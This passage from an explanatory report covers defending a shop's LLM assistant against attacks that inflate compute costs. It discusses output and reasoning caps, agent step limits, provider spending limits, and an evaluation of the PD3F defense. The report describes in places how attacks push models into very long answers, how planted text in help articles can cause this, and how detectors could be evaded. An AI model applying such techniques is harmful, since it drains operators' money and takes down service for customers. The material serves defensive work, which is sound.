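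Tokens may also be the wrong unit, because a token late in a long text takes more work than one near the beginning. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count of tokens can measure fairness for every workload, and proposes separate counters for users' experience and resource use. Sheng and colleagues' method can use a different formula to measure work, but the operator has to supply one that suits the model and hardware.

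Fair scheduling divides up a fixed amount of capacity, so it doesn't reduce the bill for a rented model.

### Caps on answers and agents

An output cap of 1,000 tokens limits the cost of answering a 200-token message to $0.0016, about one-nineteenth of the cost of the 20,000-token answer. The shop can use its own logs to choose the cap, for example by setting it just above the length of 99% of useful answers.

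Li and colleagues doubt that reasonable caps on answer length work. In their test on four GPUs, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and a cap of 256 still left the service much slower. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but that is too short for many answers.

The result depends heavily on the server used in the experiment. At the same ten prompts a minute, the shop's server would be generating about six 1,024-token answers at a time, which would take up less than 2% of its memory for requests. A cap that failed in the experiment could therefore work well for the shop, at least until the attacker sent many more requests.

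Reasoning models need a second limit, on their hidden reasoning. If one cap covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, the model may reach it before answering, and the operator pays for reasoning while the user gets no answer. A separate reasoning cap leaves room for the answer, though the answer may be worse if the model had to stop reasoning early.

An agent also needs a limit on steps. In the earlier example, ten steps cost about $0.02 and 100 cost $1.34. A ten-step limit would stop the assistant from calling a broken refund tool all night. It would also cut off a customer returning items from six orders at three steps each. A token budget for the whole task would be more flexible, because it allows many steps that each use few tokens. Neither limit covers programs that an agent leaves running in the background, so those need their own time limit.

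### Which spending limits stop use

The spending cap is the last control, but providers use similar words for settings that work differently. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification while requests continue. A monthly limit blocks requests only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". An engineer who enters $500 and overlooks that switch will be notified, but spending can continue past $500. A posture tool could check for this mistake if the provider lets it read the setting.

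| Provider and setting | What happens when spending reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | The customer gets a message, and requests continue |
| OpenAI, enforced limit for a project or the whole organization | Requests fail until the next month, or until the customer raises the limit |
| OpenAI, prepaid credit | Requests fail when the credit runs out |
| Anthropic, limit set by the customer | Requests fail until the date in the error message, or until the customer raises the limit |

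OpenAI uses error 429 both for reaching a hard spending limit and for sending requests too quickly. If the chat application waits and tries again after every 429, it may keep trying until the end of the month. It should read the more detailed code that comes with the error and switch to a backup service if the spending limit is the cause.

A provider can also change what a setting does after a customer has chosen it. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, welcomed a new monthly cap for OpenAI projects that was meant to reject requests above the limit. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications. OpenAI's current documentation again describes a hard limit. A customer who set a cap in 2024 and never checked it could have been without an enforced limit for some of the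 time since.

OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but doesn't say how long the delay lasts. Forum users have described much larger overruns. One reported almost $90 of use under a $20 limit in *How monthly usage limit works?*, and another reported $1,800 under a $1,000 cap in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*. These individual complaints are unverified and may concern older versions of the system. The shop can check enforcement itself by giving a test project a very small limit and sending requests until they fail.

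Spending can exceed a cap by roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay before the cap takes effect. An account that spends $1.80 a minute adds $18 during a ten-minute delay. In the Jet Night case, where thieves used a stolen key, costs averaged at least $2,000 a minute, so the same delay would have added at least $20,000. A limit on tokens per minute reduces the overrun by restricting how much anyone can spend during the delay.

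The chat application can also keep its own total from the token counts in each response, without waiting for billing data. That total wouldn't include calls that a thief makes directly to the provider with a stolen key, so the shop still needs the provider's cap.

### An outage or a bill

When an attack exceeds the shop's capacity, automatic scaling keeps the service running by adding machines, which the shop has to pay for. A hard spending cap limits that bill, but the service fails once spending reaches the cap.

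Suppose the shop's assistant normally answers 10,000 messages a day for $5.50. If it stops, employees have to answer the urgent messages, which costs $2,000 a day. GPUs rent for $2 an hour. An attacker with one account requests 60 answers a minute for a day, each 20,000 tokens long. The answers in progress would fill the memory of about 40 of the shop's GPUs.

| Arrangement | Service to customers | Extra cost per day |
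|---|---|---|
| Rented model, no cap | Normal | $2,592 |
| Rented model, cap of $50 a day | Stops after about 28 minutes | $50 for the model, about $2,000 for employees |
| Own servers, automatic scaling | Normal once the new machines have started | About $1,920 |
| Own server, one GPU | Very slow or unavailable | About $2,000 for employees |
| Rented model, quota of 50,000 tokens per account | Normal | Less than $0.08 |

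With one attacking account, the bill is about as large as the loss from an outage. With ten, the bill rises to $25,920 for the rented model and about $19,000 for the GPUs, while the loss from an outage stays the same. The shop can estimate that loss in advance, but without a cap, the attacker determines the size of the bill. This is a good reason to have a cap, even though it will sometimes stop the service.

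A cap also gives an attacker an easy way to turn the assistant off, much as a strict limit on password attempts lets someone lock other people's accounts. The attacker in the example would use up a $500 monthly cap in less than five hours, and the assistant would then stay off for the rest of the month unless someone raised the cap. A daily cap in the chat application limits the outage to one day.

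The quota is much cheaper than either choice, and ten accounts raise its cost only to $0.75. The shop should therefore rely first on per-account limits, and set the spending cap high enough that spending would reach it only if those limits failed. If a big sale brings five times the usual traffic, the model costs $27.50 that day, so a $50 cap leaves some room. Automatic scaling needs a maximum number of machines for the same reason.

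The shop can scale the assistant back in stages. OWASP recommends that a service under heavy load keep some of its functions running. When spending reaches $30, the shop could shorten the answers and serve only customers with an open order. At $50, it could replace the model with a page of common questions and a contact form.

### How well researchers have tested the defenses

Most methods for shortening answers are designed to save computing in ordinary use, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. For example, some stop a model's reasoning once its confidence in an answer is high enough. Such methods may help during an attack, but few researchers have tested them against one. The survey found almost no defenses designed for agents and no standard way to compare results.

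*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few systems built to resist attackers. It gives every user a reputation score. After each request, it compares the request's running time, GPU use, memory use and length with those of past genuine requests. Heavy, unusual requests lower the user's score, and the server takes its next request from the users with the highest scores.

The user's score also sets a soft limit on the length of the answer, beyond which the system makes the model more likely to write its stop token. In the experiments, the maximum limit was 4,096 tokens. If genuine answers averaged 300 tokens, a new user would have the maximum limit, and a user with half the starting score would have a limit of 2,348 tokens.

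PD3F was tested on six open models against three existing attacks.

The researchers report that with PD3F, genuine users completed more than four times as many requests as under first come, first served, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. But they configured the system to serve one request at a time, so a single long answer held up everyone else. The shop's server handles many requests at once, so PD3F would probably improve service there much less.

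The paper's conclusion claims that the system has no false positives, but in its own results for Mistral-7B, 5% to 7% of the requests the system flagged were genuine. The paper calls this figure the "FPR", which normally means the share of genuine requests that a system flags. The two can differ greatly when attacks are rare. If the shop receives 10,000 genuine messages and 100 hostile ones, and a detector flags every hostile message and 1% of the genuine ones, half of the flagged messages are genuine.

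Without an attack, PD3F made four of the six models faster and one slightly slower. The sixth, Llama-70B, took 67% longer to process the same requests than it did under first-come, first-served scheduling. That result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that PD3F preserves normal performance. They also checked the accuracy of three models' answers. Average accuracy rose for one model and fell by four percentage points for the other two, but with 100 questions per test, chance could explain these differences.

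The three attacks came from earlier work, so they weren't designed to evade PD3F. Its formulas suggest that an attacker could try. A request ten times as heavy as the average lowers the score by ten units, while a request half as heavy as the average can raise it by two, so five light requests could offset a heavy one. New accounts also start with a full score. Until someone tests PD3F against an attacker who knows how it works, its detection rate of about 99% applies only to attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

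Simpler detectors have clearer weaknesses. On Llama-8B, ordinary requests had an average perplexity of 14.6. Prompts from one attack scored more than 5,000, so a filter for strange text would catch them, but it would miss prompts from another attack, AutoDoS, which scored only 3.4. Li and colleagues tried stopping answers that repeated the same four-token sequences. Their attack still brought the service down after several tens of prompts, because the long answers repeated ideas more than exact words. The detector also slowed the server from the start because it had to inspect every answer.

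### Responding to an attack in progress

The shop can detect costly requests early if it records these signals:

- Output tokens for each account and each hour, compared with a normal day.
- The share of answers that reach the output cap, which should be small.
- The number of waiting and evicted requests, if the shop runs its own server.
- The difference between the tokens the chat application has counted and those the provider has billed.

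When several of these rise together, the engineers can respond in this order:

1. Lower the output cap and the quotas for new accounts. This takes effect quickly and affects few established customers.
2. Compare the application's token count with the provider's. If the provider's is much higher, someone may be using the key elsewhere, and the shop should revoke it.
3. Find the accounts that use the most tokens, suspend them, and cancel their unfinished answers. Suspending an account without canceling its answers could leave them running for another 12 minutes.
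4. If many unrelated customers are getting long answers on one topic, check the help articles, reviews and template for planted or contradictory text. Suspending those customers would only punish them for asking.
5. If costs keep rising, switch to the reduced service before spending reaches the cap.
6. Afterward, restore the normal limits one at a time and watch the signals after each change, since the attacker may still have unused accounts.
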